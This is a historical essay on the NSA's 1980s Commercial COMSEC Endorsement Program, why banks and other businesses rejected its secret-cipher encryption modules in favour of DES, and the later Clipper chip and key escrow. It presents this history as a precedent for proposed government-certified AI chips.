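# The NSA's Commercial COMSEC Endorsement Program and what it suggests for government-certified AI chips

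## What the program was and how its encryption modules worked

In 1984, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began the Commercial COMSEC Endorsement Program (CCEP), under which approved companies built secret, NSA-designed encryption hardware into ordinary computers, radios and network equipment. Government offices and their contractors bought these products, but banks and most other businesses did not. The program is relevant to current proposals for AI chips with government-specified controls because the government tried to get a chip it had designed into products that private customers were free not to buy.

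COMSEC is short for communications security, the protection of messages against interception or alteration. Its main tool is encryption. The sender applies a procedure E to a readable message P, using a secret number K called the key, and gets scrambled text C = E(K, P). A recipient with the same key applies the reverse procedure D to recover the message, P = D(K, C). Any such scheme is only as good as the secrecy of its keys, according to *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology.

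The encryption procedure itself can be public, as it was for unclassified government data. The National Bureau of Standards' *Data Encryption Standard* (1977) published the full cipher, usually called DES. The bureau was a civilian agency, renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. IBM had designed the cipher and, on the NSA's advice, shortened its key to 56 bits and changed some of its internal substitution tables. IBM also kept part of its reasoning secret at the NSA's request, so critics wondered whether the NSA had planted a weakness. A classified inquiry by the Senate intelligence committee found no tampering. Anyone could study DES or write it into software. NIST's later account of the cipher, also titled *Data Encryption Standard*, explains that users picked their own keys from about 10^16 possibilities.

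The NSA had two missions that could conflict. It intercepted and decoded foreign communications, and it protected American military and diplomatic ones. A strong cipher on the open market helps the second mission but can hurt the first, because foreigners may use it too. On 17 September 1984, President Reagan widened the protective mission by signing National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), made the NSA's director "National Manager" for the field, with authority to review and approve all security standards and equipment. It gave no such authority over private companies, which the government was to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist." In 1987, Congress narrowed the NSA's role inside government by giving the National Bureau of Standards back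 most of the responsibility for computer security outside classified work.

### The problem as the NSA saw it

Walter Deeley took over the NSA's communications security organization in 1983, after a career in signals intelligence. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999), the NSA's internal history, quotes him telling a congressional committee that the United States ranked "in the top half of the Third World countries" at protecting its communications. He also complained of customers who "really didn't want our products". The agency's remedy, which it called the New Way of Doing Business, was to put encryption on a chip and have commercial manufacturers produce it.

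Daniel Knauf, an analyst in the same organization, explained the reasoning in a talk to an industry convention, *Communications Security and the Problem of Hamlet* (Knauf, 1986), in which he compared the country's slowness with Hamlet's. He probably gave the talk in January 1985, only a few months after the program began. An editor's note dates it to 29 January 1986, but Knauf speaks of contracts that the NSA "will" award in early 1985, and the latest dated press article in the talk is from December 1984.

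Knauf started from AT&T's estimate that 70 percent of its domestic traffic went by satellite or microwave tower. Both spread their signals over a wide area, so an eavesdropper with a suitable receiver and a well-placed antenna can intercept them without tapping a wire. The NSA's devices for protecting such traffic typically cost $5,000 to $35,000 each, sometimes more than the rest of the system they protected. They also took 10 to 12 years to get from a statement of need to delivery, and by then the equipment around them had advanced.

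Much of the expense came from engineering the interfaces between each specialized device and the system it served, rather than from the cryptography. This work kept contracts small and prices high, and classification further limited who could buy the equipment. Knauf therefore wanted a short list of standard chip sets that manufacturers would design into their equipment from the start. In *Applied Cryptography*, a standard textbook, Schneier (1996) describes the economic reasoning behind this idea: the military had always paid for such equipment alone, and the price would fall for everyone if companies could also sell it to businesses.

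That argument depended on businesses wanting the product. Knauf thought they did, and that a shortage of equipment had "artificially depressed the latent demand". The talk also contains evidence against this. American Satellite, a carrier, had offered its customers encryption for about 10 percent extra and found few takers, and an analyst at SRI International, a research institute, doubted that there was much private demand at all. Knauf answered that users did not know the risk, since a competent eavesdropper leaves no trace. He may have been right, but a shortage of equipment cannot explain why customers declined encryption already on sale at a modest premium, and the plan to lower prices through volume depended on those same customers.

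### Who was supposed to buy

The NSA described the program to defense contractors in its *Telecommunications Protection Bulletin* in November 1984. The agency presented two narrow aims there. It wanted companies to help develop new cryptographic devices "for Government and Government contractor use", and commercial systems sold to the government to meet proper standards for classified information. A few vendors had already signed agreements, and the agency expected the first products in 1986.

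Knauf gives a longer list of customers, saying vendors would sell "to government, commercial, and private entities". If the talk dates from January 1985, either the program's aim widened within about two months or the NSA had told contractors only the part that concerned them. The second explanation has some support, because the same bulletin promised the private sector a new secure telephone.

Government contractors had a customer that asked for protective equipment and paid for it, while banks and oil companies did not. An NSA instruction of June 1984 required agencies to work out their contractors' needs early in the contracting process. That October, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told the military departments that contractors could buy the equipment directly from authorized vendors and recover the cost through their contracts, as they did with other security expenses. Knauf said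 officials were considering federal tax incentives for buyers of NSA-approved devices, which suggests that the agency knew awareness campaigns might not be enough.

The government side of the business lasted longest. The NSA's *Commercial COMSEC Evaluation Program*, a web page archived in 2012, describes a program with the same initials and almost the same name, through which the agency sought products of "direct and obvious benefit" to Defense Department customers.

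### One product, from application to sale

Suppose that in 1986 a company wanted to sell a desktop computer with the NSA's encryption inside. In the program's terms the computer was the host product and the encryption hardware was the module. The company first had to pass four tests, which the NSA listed for the Office of Technology Assessment:

1. It was free of foreign ownership, control or influence, under the rules of the Defense Investigative Service, the Pentagon's industrial security office.
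2. It held a facility clearance from that service, or could get one.
3. Its proposed host product made "obvious market sense" in the NSA's estimation.
4. It could make products that met or exceeded the NSA's minimum standards of quality and reliability.

The clearance was necessary because the cryptographic design was classified, even though the finished product was not. The NSA did not consider this a great burden, pointing out that the country had more than 13,000 cleared facilities. The congressional office was less sure about small firms, which often had no other reason to clear anyone. Under the third test, the NSA could reject a product because it disagreed with the vendor's reading of the market. This was odd, because the agency defended the program as one in which vendors judged the market for themselves and chose what to build. The agency promised to decide fairly and to let vendors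 argue their case.

The company and the NSA then signed a memorandum of understanding, under which the agency contributed the cryptography and the company funded the host product. In the first version Knauf described, the NSA provided the essential elements of a cryptographic design and a set of standards, and the vendor built to them. In a variation, the NSA supplied finished modules or chip sets, with technical standards for integrating them. By November 1986 the agency had about 40 of these partnerships. It told the congressional office that the program had attracted more host vendors than its older program for endorsing DES products, which it planned to end.

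The modules came from a sister program, the Development Center for Embedded COMSEC Products. Eleven large corporations had joined it: AT&T Technologies, GTE, Harris, Honeywell, Hughes Aircraft, IBM, Intel, Motorola, RCA, Rockwell International and Xerox. The government owned the designs. Each firm could see the documentation for all of them and chose which to manufacture. Once the NSA had evaluated and approved a firm's modules, the firm could put them into its own products or sell them to other qualified vendors.

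IBM might well be both a supplier to our computer maker and its competitor, and some would-be vendors told the office they feared that situation. The NSA replied that electronics firms routinely sold components to their rivals, and that it would look for more manufacturers if a module lacked competing sources.

The module was a set of integrated circuits, or a circuit board carrying them, that could interface with an ordinary microprocessor. The computer sent it digital data and got encrypted data back, and the user was not supposed to notice. The module used an algorithm that the NSA had designed and did not publish. The agency wanted the module to be unclassified, so that people without clearances could buy it and keep it on a desk, even though it contained a classified cipher. That required a chip that nobody could open to read out the cipher. The congressional office called the modules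 "tamperproof", but the NSA listed the weaker "tamper resistance" when it announced the modules for classified use.

Sealing the cipher in hardware also suited the NSA's other mission, signals intelligence. Anyone with the skill could write DES in software and send it abroad, but a secret algorithm in a sealed chip could spread only with the hardware, and the NSA planned accountability requirements for every module. However, outsiders could not check the cipher. The Office of Technology Assessment was unsure whether even the eleven manufacturers knew all the criteria behind it, although they knew enough to build the hardware. Customers had to rely on the NSA's assurance that the cipher was strong. That assurance had some value because the agency was the country's leading authority on cryptography, but DES users could also turn to independent evaluations.

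The NSA wanted each module to handle other security functions besides encryption, so that vendors had fewer to add and fewer chances to get them wrong. Some commercial products had no room for such a module, so for unclassified uses the agency also offered a bare chip, which it called a "naked key generator" and which left more of the security work to the vendor.

With the module in place, the company submitted its computer for endorsement. An endorsement was the NSA's statement that the product met its security specifications for a particular level of protection, so a product endorsed for unclassified data could not be used for classified data. On 1 December 1986, the agency's list of endorsed information security products included about 30 cryptographic products from 14 firms, and a separate list of products still under development was about as long. Probably not all of these products came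 from the new program, since its first secure system had come out only that year.

Under the endorsement program, the vendor designed the product, carried the commercial risk, and handled marketing, sales and support after endorsement. Traditionally, the NSA had acted as the central buyer. Under another new scheme of the time, a licensed firm instead built an existing NSA device to the agency's drawings and sold it to authorized customers.

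### The family of modules

The NSA sorted the modules by the information they could protect. Type 1 was for classified information and Type 2 was for sensitive but unclassified information. Within each type, the models differed mainly in speed. The agency gave out these details in June 1986 at a meeting of an engineering society's privacy subcommittee.

| Data rate | Type 1 module | Uses the NSA suggested for Type 1 | Type 2 counterpart |
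|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 kilobits per second | WINDSTER | Handheld radios, pocket pagers, telephones | EDGESHOT |
| Up to 10 megabits per second | TEPACHE | Minicomputers, modems, local area networks, word processors | BULLETPROOF |
| Up to 20 megabits per second | FORESEE | Satellite, microwave and fiber optic links, mainframe computers | BRUSHSTROKE |

A fourth Type 1 module, INDICTOR, was a lower-performance companion to WINDSTER. Each module offered six to nine modes of encryption. The NSA intended Type 1 and Type 2 modules of the same speed class to work together, so that an agency that handled classified information could communicate securely with a supplier that did not. In 1986, however, the NSA had given only names and data rates for the Type 2 modules and said they would be available at some future date. Businesses could not yet buy them, while DES equipment was already on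 the market.

Schneier describes a different scheme with four types: one for the military, one for sensitive government data, one for corporations and one for export. The congressional report is the better guide to the program's early years, because its staff worked from the NSA's own letters and announcements while the program was getting started. Schneier summarized the program in a few paragraphs nine years later. An export type is also hard to reconcile with the agency's first announcement of the Type 2 modules, which ruled out international use and use by non-American entities. The NSA may have added categories later, but in 1987 Type 2 was the option for a private firm that wanted a module.

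### Who would make the keys

A module cannot encrypt anything until someone loads a key into it, and keys need regular replacement. For Type 1 modules, the NSA planned to supply keys through its own secure management system, and the modules could receive new keys electronically or over the air.

The agency had a good security reason to keep control of this. In May 1985 the FBI arrested John Walker, who had been stealing keys and selling them to the Soviet Union since 1968. Johnson attributes the damage to how widely and easily available the keys were. Electronic delivery from a central source leaves fewer paper tapes for someone like Walker to copy.

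For Type 2, the Office of Technology Assessment reported that it was "not clear" whether private firms would be able to control key generation independently of the NSA. Whoever generates a key can keep a copy and use it to read the traffic. Some in industry worried that the new designs would let the NSA eavesdrop on companies. Nothing in the office's account shows that the agency planned to, but with a secret cipher and NSA-made keys, a customer would have had no way to rule it out.

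Two precedents differed on whether the government should generate keys for private users. When NBS was preparing DES, it took the position that no government agency should do so. It would advise users on how to make good keys but leave them to generate their own. For its new secure telephone, the STU-III, the NSA let private buyers run their own procedures for handling keys but required them to order the keys from the agency through the vendor.

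Schneier later wrote that users of the modules had to get their keys from the NSA. The agency may have settled the question of who would supply the keys as it had for the telephone, but one line in a textbook is weak evidence for what happened with each type of module. In early 1987, a company considering Type 2 modules had no definite answer, and bankers, who had chosen their own DES keys for years, were already telling the NSA that they would not let it take over that task.

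## Why banks and other businesses turned the modules down

The NSA could not make banks buy its modules, but it could make DES, the main alternative, less attractive. In 1986, it announced that it would stop endorsing new DES products on 1 January 1988 and offer the endorsement program's secret ciphers instead.

The NSA had endorsed DES equipment for government use since October 1982. A vendor first sent its DES chip to NBS, which tested whether the chip carried out the cipher correctly. The NSA then checked the whole product against a federal standard that required locks, alarms and regular self-tests. By October 1986, it had endorsed 32 families of equipment, about 400 models, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Government offices could keep using these models indefinitely.

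Businesses could still buy DES products without anyone's endorsement. But Smid and Branstad (1988), in *The Data Encryption Standard*, wrote that businesses had adopted DES partly because the government's backing implied it was secure. Both men worked at NBS, which had issued DES. After the NSA's announcement, some users concluded that DES was no longer safe and reportedly put off buying any encryption.

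The NSA's stated reason was that DES had become a worthwhile target because it was public and widely used. An agency executive told the congressional office that there was no evidence anyone had broken it. The timing was defensible, since users and vendors at NBS workshops before DES came out had judged that its key would be long enough for only 10 to 15 years.

The agency made an exception for electronic funds transfers because the Treasury had ordered in August 1984 that all federal funds transfers carry DES-based authentication by June 1988. To authenticate a payment order, the sender runs it through the cipher with a secret key and attaches the resulting check value. The recipient repeats the calculation, and if someone has changed $1,900 to $9,100 on the way, the two values do not match. The Treasury's deadline for banks that handled its payments therefore fell five months after the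 NSA planned to stop endorsing DES. In November 1985, the NSA promised to support DES indefinitely for the financial industry.

### What the banks already had

Banks used DES to protect the PINs that customers typed into cash machines. The Clearing House Interbank Payments System, a private network, used it to authenticate about 560,000 messages a week, worth $1.5 trillion. Citibank had more than 4,000 encrypted links overseas. By late 1986, the Federal Reserve had encrypted over 60 percent of its connections with banks and planned to encrypt nearly all the rest within a year.

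Insurers also pushed banks toward DES. Some raised premiums for electronic transfers or required authentication methods that the American National Standards Institute had approved, which at the time meant DES. In mid-1986, one West Coast bank's annual premium rose from about $1 million to $5 million, and its deductible from $1 million to $10 million.

The American Bankers Association told Congress that the industry had put years of work and several million dollars into DES equipment. That was a small sum for the industry, and coordinating a change was probably the bigger obstacle. About a decade later, when banks were looking for a successor to DES, an association official said in American Banker's *In Encryption Politics, Some Good News for Bankers* that more than 100,000 devices used the cipher and that banks could not change them one at a time because "otherwise they don't talk to each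 other."

To make switching easier, the NSA offered to work with the makers of DES chips on replacements that would run its new ciphers and fit the same sockets, pin for pin, so that equipment makers could keep their designs. By the agency's own account, none of the chip makers was interested. The congressional office gives no reason. A machine with the new chip still could not have exchanged encrypted messages with one that used DES, and the chip makers already had a DES product to sell.

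### The objections and the NSA's answers

Outsiders could not test the new ciphers, which the NSA kept secret on the grounds that a well-known cipher attracts attackers. Smid and Branstad agreed, and added that an attacker often has to work out what a secret cipher is before trying to break it. But they warned against relying on secrecy. Secret ciphers usually leak eventually, so governments design theirs on the assumption that an enemy will learn the details. They also cited a then-recent article whose author had easily recovered and broken five secret ciphers.

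The bankers probably did not reject the modules because of secrecy alone. They had adopted DES even though IBM and the NSA kept some of the reasoning behind its design secret, and in mid-1987 they were still discussing with the NSA whether it could supply an acceptable module for use abroad.

Control of the keys mattered more to the bankers. They regarded NSA control as "an unacceptable transfer of bank responsibility to a Government agency," in the congressional office's words. The way authentication works helps to explain why, since anyone who holds the key can compute a valid check value and so could forge a payment order as well as read one. The NSA does not seem to have said clearly whether users could choose their own keys, and Smid and Branstad still listed this as an open question in 1988. In about 1996, American Banker reported that the program had included a way for the agency to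 keep copies of keys. But that article followed a public fight over just such a scheme, and the sources from the 1980s describe the matter as unsettled.

The rules on foreign use were a practical obstacle for any bank with overseas business. The NSA at first ruled out all foreign use of Type 2 modules, whereas banks could get export licenses for DES equipment. In February 1987, the agency softened its position. It now wanted American firms, and foreign subsidiaries that stayed American-owned, to be able to use Type 2 products abroad. Foreign firms might get them too, depending on the country and on agreements between governments.

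This helped a company that wanted to encrypt messages between its own offices. It did much less for a bank, which exchanges payment orders with foreign banks it does not own. Those banks might refuse an American cipher even if the NSA allowed them to have it. Smid and Branstad thought that international networks might need gateways to decrypt messages sent in one country's cipher and re-encrypt them in another's. The messages would be readable inside the gateway, so both banks would have to trust whoever ran it.

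The modules also could not be offered as software, because anyone with a copy of the program could study the secret cipher. The federal standard for DES required government users to use hardware too, which NBS argued was faster and harder for an adversary to alter unnoticed. But businesses were free to ignore that rule, and many did. DES software ran at about 20,000 bits per second on a personal computer, which was slow but good enough for many purposes, and some vendors gave it away.

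DES hardware was also fairly cheap by 1988. Chips sold for under $100, encryption boards for personal computers for under $1,000, and stand-alone units for under $3,000. About 20 vendors had made DES chips by January 1987, according to the congressional report's appendix on DES.

Would-be vendors of the NSA's modules had complained about security clearances and about having to buy from larger rivals. Smid and Branstad saw a risk for customers too, because restricted competition can raise prices. They also pointed out that very secure equipment tends to cost more, which reduces the number of buyers and raises the price of each unit further. The NSA had hoped that a larger market would bring prices down. It replied that it wanted competition in technology but not in cryptography. It said that competition between ciphers did nothing to lower costs and could harm national security.

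The bankers association began explaining its members' needs to the NSA in October 1985 and was still doing so in February 1987, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The NSA eventually agreed to support the industry's use of DES until an acceptable replacement was available. This left the banks to judge what was acceptable, and they had little reason to hurry. The Office also learned of unpublicized plans among American banks to bypass the NSA's ciphers.

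All of this happened before Type 2 modules were on sale. The bankers turned down a plan without knowing its price or key arrangements, so their refusal is weaker evidence of how they would have responded to a finished product with better terms.

### How much businesses wanted encryption at all

Unlike most businesses, banks already depended on encryption. Other companies may have turned the modules down simply because they had little interest in encrypting their communications at all.

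Two surveys from late 1986 asked respondents to rank the adversaries from whom their organizations most needed to protect unclassified information. The congressional office questioned 26 computer audit directors of very large corporations, nearly all outside the defense industry and 42 percent in banking. The accounting and consulting firm Ernst & Whinney put some of the same questions to people attending a computer security conference and got 562 forms back, a response rate of 12 percent. The table gives the share of respondents who ranked each adversary first or second.

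| Adversary | Audit directors | Ernst & Whinney, business | Ernst & Whinney, government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors | 92% | 89% | 35% |
| Own employees | 31% | 43% | 53% |
| Customers | 27% | 35% | 34% |
| Public interest groups | 19% | 15% | 48% |
| Suppliers | 15% | 11% | 24% |
| Foreign governments | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The NSA designed its modules to stop foreign intelligence services. On average, business respondents ranked foreign governments last in the first survey and tied for last with public interest groups in the second. Government respondents ranked foreign governments first.

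Neither survey can support precise conclusions. The office said that its sample was far too small to represent American industry. The people at the conference had an interest in security, and few of them answered. No more than 49 of the 141 government respondents ranked any given adversary. Although business respondents gave foreign governments a low ranking on average, the middle column shows that 30 percent put them first or second, so a substantial minority in business shared the NSA's view of the threat.

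About a third of the audit directors reported significant security problems in the previous two years. Most of these involved unauthorized access or damage to data, and only one company reported losing confidential information. The congressional office noted that companies might not notice such losses, as Knauf had argued. But a company that hasn't noticed any losses is unlikely to pay much to prevent them, even if some have occurred.

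Spending followed a similar pattern. The Electronic Industries Association, a trade group, estimated in a study with the NSA that American organizations budgeted $1.5 billion for communications security in 1986 and the same amount for computer security. The private sector accounted for about 75 percent of the computer security budget but only 27 percent of the communications security budget, and that 27 percent included defense firms. The private-sector figures are rough because 64 of the 75 organizations the association interviewed were federal agencies, but they suggest that companies were willing to spend on security and had priorities other than preventing eavesdropping.

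Businesses showed little interest in encrypted communications long afterwards. In *Under the Radar*, a history of the NSA's work on private-sector security, Landau (2014) observes that few customers demanded strong communications security until the 2013 leaks about NSA surveillance. Google began encrypting Gmail by default only in 2010.

Weak demand probably explains most of the refusals outside banking, since a company that would not buy a $100 DES chip had little use for an alternative with a secret algorithm. It cannot explain why banks refused, because they were buying encryption in quantity and had specific complaints about the NSA's version. The program needed banks as its natural first customers, and it needed other businesses to create a mass market that would bring down prices.

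### The secure telephone

The NSA's STU-III telephone used a classified cipher and keys supplied by the NSA, two of the features that the bankers disliked. It did not use the endorsement program's standard modules, but the agency meant it, like them, for both government and private buyers.

The plan was to produce 500,000 telephones at $2,000 each. In July 1986, the NSA gave AT&T, RCA and Motorola contracts for the first 49,640 at a total of about $190 million, or $3,827 each, nearly twice the goal. An option in the contracts would have lowered the price of further units to between $2,400 and $2,600. Only about 300 of the first batch were Type 2 units, for unclassified use. By January 1987, government contractors had ordered about 200 telephones of any kind. The vendors' market studies suggested private sales of one to two million, but the studies were admittedly tentative, and the vendors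 still called the private market "embryonic."

Landau writes that the telephone sold in the hundreds of thousands and that its use was limited to the government and defense contractors. It was also more convenient than the previous model, whose central key-management system made calls very slow. Secret ciphers and NSA keys were evidently no great obstacle for buyers who already trusted the agency and often had to use approved equipment. The case is weaker evidence about private companies, which may have stayed away out of distrust or because they saw no need for a secure telephone.

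### What became of the program

Congress settled part of the dispute with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which returned most unclassified work to NBS, put NBS in charge of related telecommunications standards, and left the NSA with an advisory role. The NSA could still endorse products, but it no longer had the position from which it had hoped to replace DES across the government.

DES was also due for its five-year review, and in March 1987 NBS asked the public whether to keep the standard, withdraw it or narrow its use. This was a separate question from whether the NSA would endorse DES products, though Schneier conflates the two. Of the 33 comments, 31 favored keeping DES for another five years. Twelve of the 33 came from federal agencies, so at least ten agencies wanted to keep DES, even though the government was supposed to be the surest market for the NSA's replacement. Many commenters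 said there was no adequate alternative.

The Secretary of Commerce reaffirmed DES unchanged. Agencies could apply for waivers to use devices from the endorsement program instead, if those devices matched DES devices in cost and performance. The NSA had wanted its ciphers to become the normal choice for unclassified data, but agencies now had to justify using them. The government renewed DES again in 1993 and finally allowed vendors to have software versions certified. The acting head of NIST cited the large installed base of DES as one reason to be cautious about replacing it.

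No sales figures for Type 2 modules seem to have been published. The best indirect evidence is the NSA's *Information Systems Security Products and Services Catalogue* (1992). Its list of Type 1 products fills 14 pages, while the Type 2 list has six entries on two pages. One of the six is test equipment and several others are components. BULLETPROOF is the only one of the three standard Type 2 modules listed. The count slightly understates Type 2 because the catalogue lists both versions of the STU-III under Type 1.

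DES products take up 68 pages of the same catalogue, four years after the NSA had planned to stop endorsing new ones. One of the Type 2 entries, a device that protects connections to computers and networks, needed a waiver from the DES standard before the Defense Department could use it for unclassified computer data.

The catalogue also states that only the government and contractors or entities it sponsored could buy and use the endorsed cryptographic products. Knauf had promised sales to "private entities," but by 1992 an ordinary bank was not eligible to buy them.

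The endorsement program survived as the Commercial COMSEC Evaluation Program. NIST's glossary entry *commercial COMSEC evaluation program (CCEP)* describes a similar division of labor, in which the NSA provides standards, algorithms and evaluations, and companies design and manufacture the product. According to the NSA page archived in 2012, vendors begin with a questionnaire, which the agency uses to decide whether there is a business case.

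To protect classified information, the NSA now looks first to a different approach, Commercial Solutions for Classified. A government customer combines commercial products that independent laboratories have tested, following a design that the NSA has approved. A typical network encrypts data in two separate layers, one inside the other. The products use open standards, which the agency says lets customers keep up with commercial technology and may save them money through competition. The NSA still supplies government-designed equipment for needs that commercial products cannot meet.

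## From NSA-issued keys to key escrow: the Clipper chip

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls with DES and worked with any ordinary wired telephone. It was the first such product with a major corporation's marketing behind it, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study commissioned by Congress. The government feared a mass market for telephones that the police could not tap. It responded with the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with a secret NSA cipher but let investigators with legal authority decrypt them. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, a third party holds a copy of a key, or parts of it, for authorized officials to use.

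FBI director Sessions described the plan to the White House in February 1993 in *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions, 1993). He explained that the NSA had developed the chip at the Justice Department's request. The government would buy 9,000 of AT&T's devices, modified to use Clipper, for about $1,000 each, half what the FBI was paying for the NSA's own secure telephones. The $9 million would probably come from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets. The White House announced Clipper publicly on 16 April 1993.

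### How the chip worked

The chip's cipher, Skipjack, encrypted 64 bits at a time in 32 rounds, using an 80-bit key. This was 24 bits longer than a DES key, so Skipjack had 2^24 (about 17 million) times as many possible keys. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) calculated in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* that if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would be 24 × 1.5 = 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993.

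Each chip also had its own permanent key, called the unit key (U). Mykotronx, a California company, programmed the chips in a vault-like room. Dorothy Denning, one of the Skipjack reviewers, described the process in an account that Bellovin (1994) circulated in *a bit more information on key escrow*. Two government agencies, NIST and the Treasury Department, served as escrow agents, and each sent an officer with a random number on a floppy disk. To make U, a computer combined the two numbers with the chip's identifier and some arbitrary typing by the officers. Each agency then kept one of U's two components, encrypted, in a safe that took two people to open. NIST (1994) told a Senate subcommittee that someone who stole one component would learn nothing about U.

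AT&T's device made a fresh session key K for every call, outside the Clipper chip, so the NSA did not have to supply keys as it did for the STU-III. Before encrypting the call with K, the chip produced a law enforcement access field. *Clipper Chip Technology*, a technical note of 30 April 1993, gives its contents:

access field = E(F, [E(U, K), serial number, authentication pattern])

The chip encrypted K with U, which gave 80 bits. It added a 25-bit serial number and a 23-bit authentication pattern, then encrypted all 128 bits with a family key F that every Clipper chip shared. It sent the resulting field to the other telephone at the start of the call. The two chips needed this field to synchronize, and manufacturers could program them to refuse a call if someone had altered the field. In 1994, AT&T researcher Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in this part of the system that could let a user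 get around the escrow, according to Crypto Museum's *SKIPJACK*.

To listen to a call, investigators had to go through these steps:

1. They obtained legal authority, normally a court order, to tap a particular telephone line.
2. If they found Clipper encryption on the line, they used a special decryption device containing F to open the access field and read the chip's serial number.
3. They sent the serial number to both escrow agents, with a certification of their legal authority.
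4. Officers from the two agencies loaded their components of U into the decryption device, along with an expiry date.
5. The device rebuilt U, used it to recover K, and decrypted both sides of the conversation.

When the authority expired, the investigators had to delete U. An operator did this by hand in the first version, and the government planned to automate it. The escrow agents did not learn whose telephone it was. NIST estimated that the escrow facilities would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

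### What Clipper kept from the earlier program

Like the NSA's modules, Clipper put a secret NSA cipher in a tamper-resistant chip that people without clearances could own. The government again decided who could make it. In July 1993, the White House aide John Podesta told an industry and privacy group that Mykotronx had received the design contract in late 1991 without competition, because it had the expertise, secure premises and cleared staff. Other firms could join if they met the security requirements. Podesta also expected government purchasing to create a private market, since private citizens had bought earlier secure products by "piggybacking" on the government's development work.

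The cipher was now also kept secret to make the escrow work. If Skipjack had been public, a company could have built a telephone that exchanged calls with Clipper telephones but sent a useless access field. Brickell and colleagues concluded that Skipjack would be just as strong if it were public. Customers therefore had to accept a secret cipher largely for the government's benefit.

The treatment of keys changed more. The NSA had left businesses unsure whether it would make the keys for Type 2 modules, and so whether it could read their messages. With Clipper, the government openly kept a means of access but gave it to two civilian agencies and set legal conditions on its use. The NSA told the National Research Council that it would seek escrowed keys only against legitimate foreign intelligence targets. Users gained control over their session keys, but the chip put every session key into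 an access field, so this control didn't protect them from the escrow system.

### How strong the link is

The NSA reused cipher work from the 1980s in Clipper. It is much less clear that Clipper grew out of the endorsement program itself.

The best evidence is the history of Skipjack. The five outside experts who reviewed it, and who were briefed by its designer, wrote that it was representative of a family of ciphers the NSA had developed in 1980 for classified information, and that Skipjack's initial design dated from 1987. *Clipper Chip Technology* dates the start of the design to 1985 and the end of the evaluation to 1990. The two accounts may count different stages as the beginning, but both place the work in the endorsement program's early years. The NSA also intended Skipjack for the same use as the Type 2 modules, protecting sensitive but unclassified information.

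The NSA seems to have added escrow to a cipher that it already had. Podesta said that the agency had developed the cipher for unclassified defense systems. In June 1994, NIST told the Senate that the escrow idea came from the NSA and was about five years old, which dates it to about 1989.

However, this does not show that any endorsement-program module used Skipjack. The reviewers do not mention the program, and the NSA announced the Type 2 modules in 1986 but was still evaluating the cipher several years later. A later Type 2 product could have used Skipjack.

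Clipper's technology came entirely from Capstone, according to the National Research Council. Capstone was a more capable chip that the NSA had been developing for several years before 1993. It used Skipjack and the same escrow system, and added digital signatures, a method of agreeing on keys and a random number generator. The NSA put it into Fortezza, a card that plugged into a personal computer. Fortezza resembled the modules of the 1980s in that a computer maker could leave several security functions to one sealed unit. The National Research Council also connects the two, describing the NSA's approach of the mid-1980s as "reflected" in Fortezza. That is evidence of a similar approach, but not of shared circuits or contracts.

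There was some overlap in suppliers. AT&T, which had been one of the eleven firms approved to make modules, sold the first Clipper telephone, but it had designed that telephone around DES and switched to Clipper only after the government intervened. Neither Mykotronx nor VLSI Technology, which fabricated the chips, was among the eleven. There is less evidence of overlap in staff. Levy (2001), in *Clipper Chip*, credits the chip to Clinton Brooks of the NSA, but a shared employer does not establish that Brooks or the chip's other developers had worked on the endorsement program.

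### The argument over escrow

The law-enforcement case for key escrow rested on the value of wiretaps. In written answers to the Senate (*Hearing on the Administration's Key Escrow Encryption Standard*, 1994), the NSA said, citing the Justice Department, that wiretaps had helped secure more than 20,000 felony convictions since the early 1980s. Most criminals did not yet use encryption, but the NSA expected public demand to make some standard form of it common on the telephone network. Criminals would then have it without seeking it out.

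Critics replied that no competent criminal or spy would buy a telephone whose keys the government held. The NSA answered that criminals mostly wanted equipment that was easy to get and worked with everyone else's. It argued that if escrowed encryption became the standard, prudent criminals would have to find less efficient ways to operate, "and foolish ones may be caught."

This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on escrowed encryption becoming the standard. Clipper was voluntary, and people could keep using products without escrow. They could also encrypt a message with DES software before sending it through a Clipper device. The NSA and NIST acknowledged that investigators could not detect the DES layer until they had removed the Clipper layer.

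Critics were also concerned about the risk to honest users. The National Research Council considered escrowed encryption safer than no encryption, which is what most people had, but less safe than the same encryption without escrow, because it contained a deliberate weakness that someone might exploit if the safeguards failed. Sessions had warned that anyone who obtained the list of chip keys might be able to decrypt calls without authorization. NIST thought that the divided keys, locked safes and audits made this very unlikely. But nobody could change a chip's unit key, so a worried user would have to buy a new chip.

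When NIST asked for comments on making Clipper a federal standard, nearly all those from industry and individuals were hostile. The Federal Register (1994) lists objections over privacy, American competitiveness, the secret cipher, the restrictions on software and the lack of procedures for escrowing keys. Over 80 percent of these comments made the same points as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, so they partly reflect an organized campaign. EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the chip, reports that more than 50,000 people responded to a petition against it.

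### How many people bought it

The government adopted the standard anyway, as NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). It covered voice, fax and low-speed computer data sent by telephone. It was voluntary even for federal agencies and left DES in place. Its main practical effect, as NIST explained when announcing it, was that agencies could require escrow in their purchases without first getting a waiver from the DES standard, which devices from the endorsement program had needed. In October 1994, lawyers at the Congressional Research Service concluded that the administration would need new legislation to require Clipper beyond federal computer systems.

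By early 1996, AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone devices, according to the National Research Council. Two of the four models contained Clipper, and government customers were the main buyers of the Clipper-only model. If the FBI's planned purchase of 9,000 went ahead in full, all other buyers took a total of 1,000 to 6,000 devices, some of them without escrow. AT&T's product literature did not feature Clipper, though the company did not hide that it used the chip.

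These figures show that Clipper did not create a mass market. They are weaker evidence that escrow drove customers away, because AT&T's models without escrow did not sell in large numbers either. NIST told the Senate in 1994 that demand for encryption had always been limited and that the government accounted for most of it.

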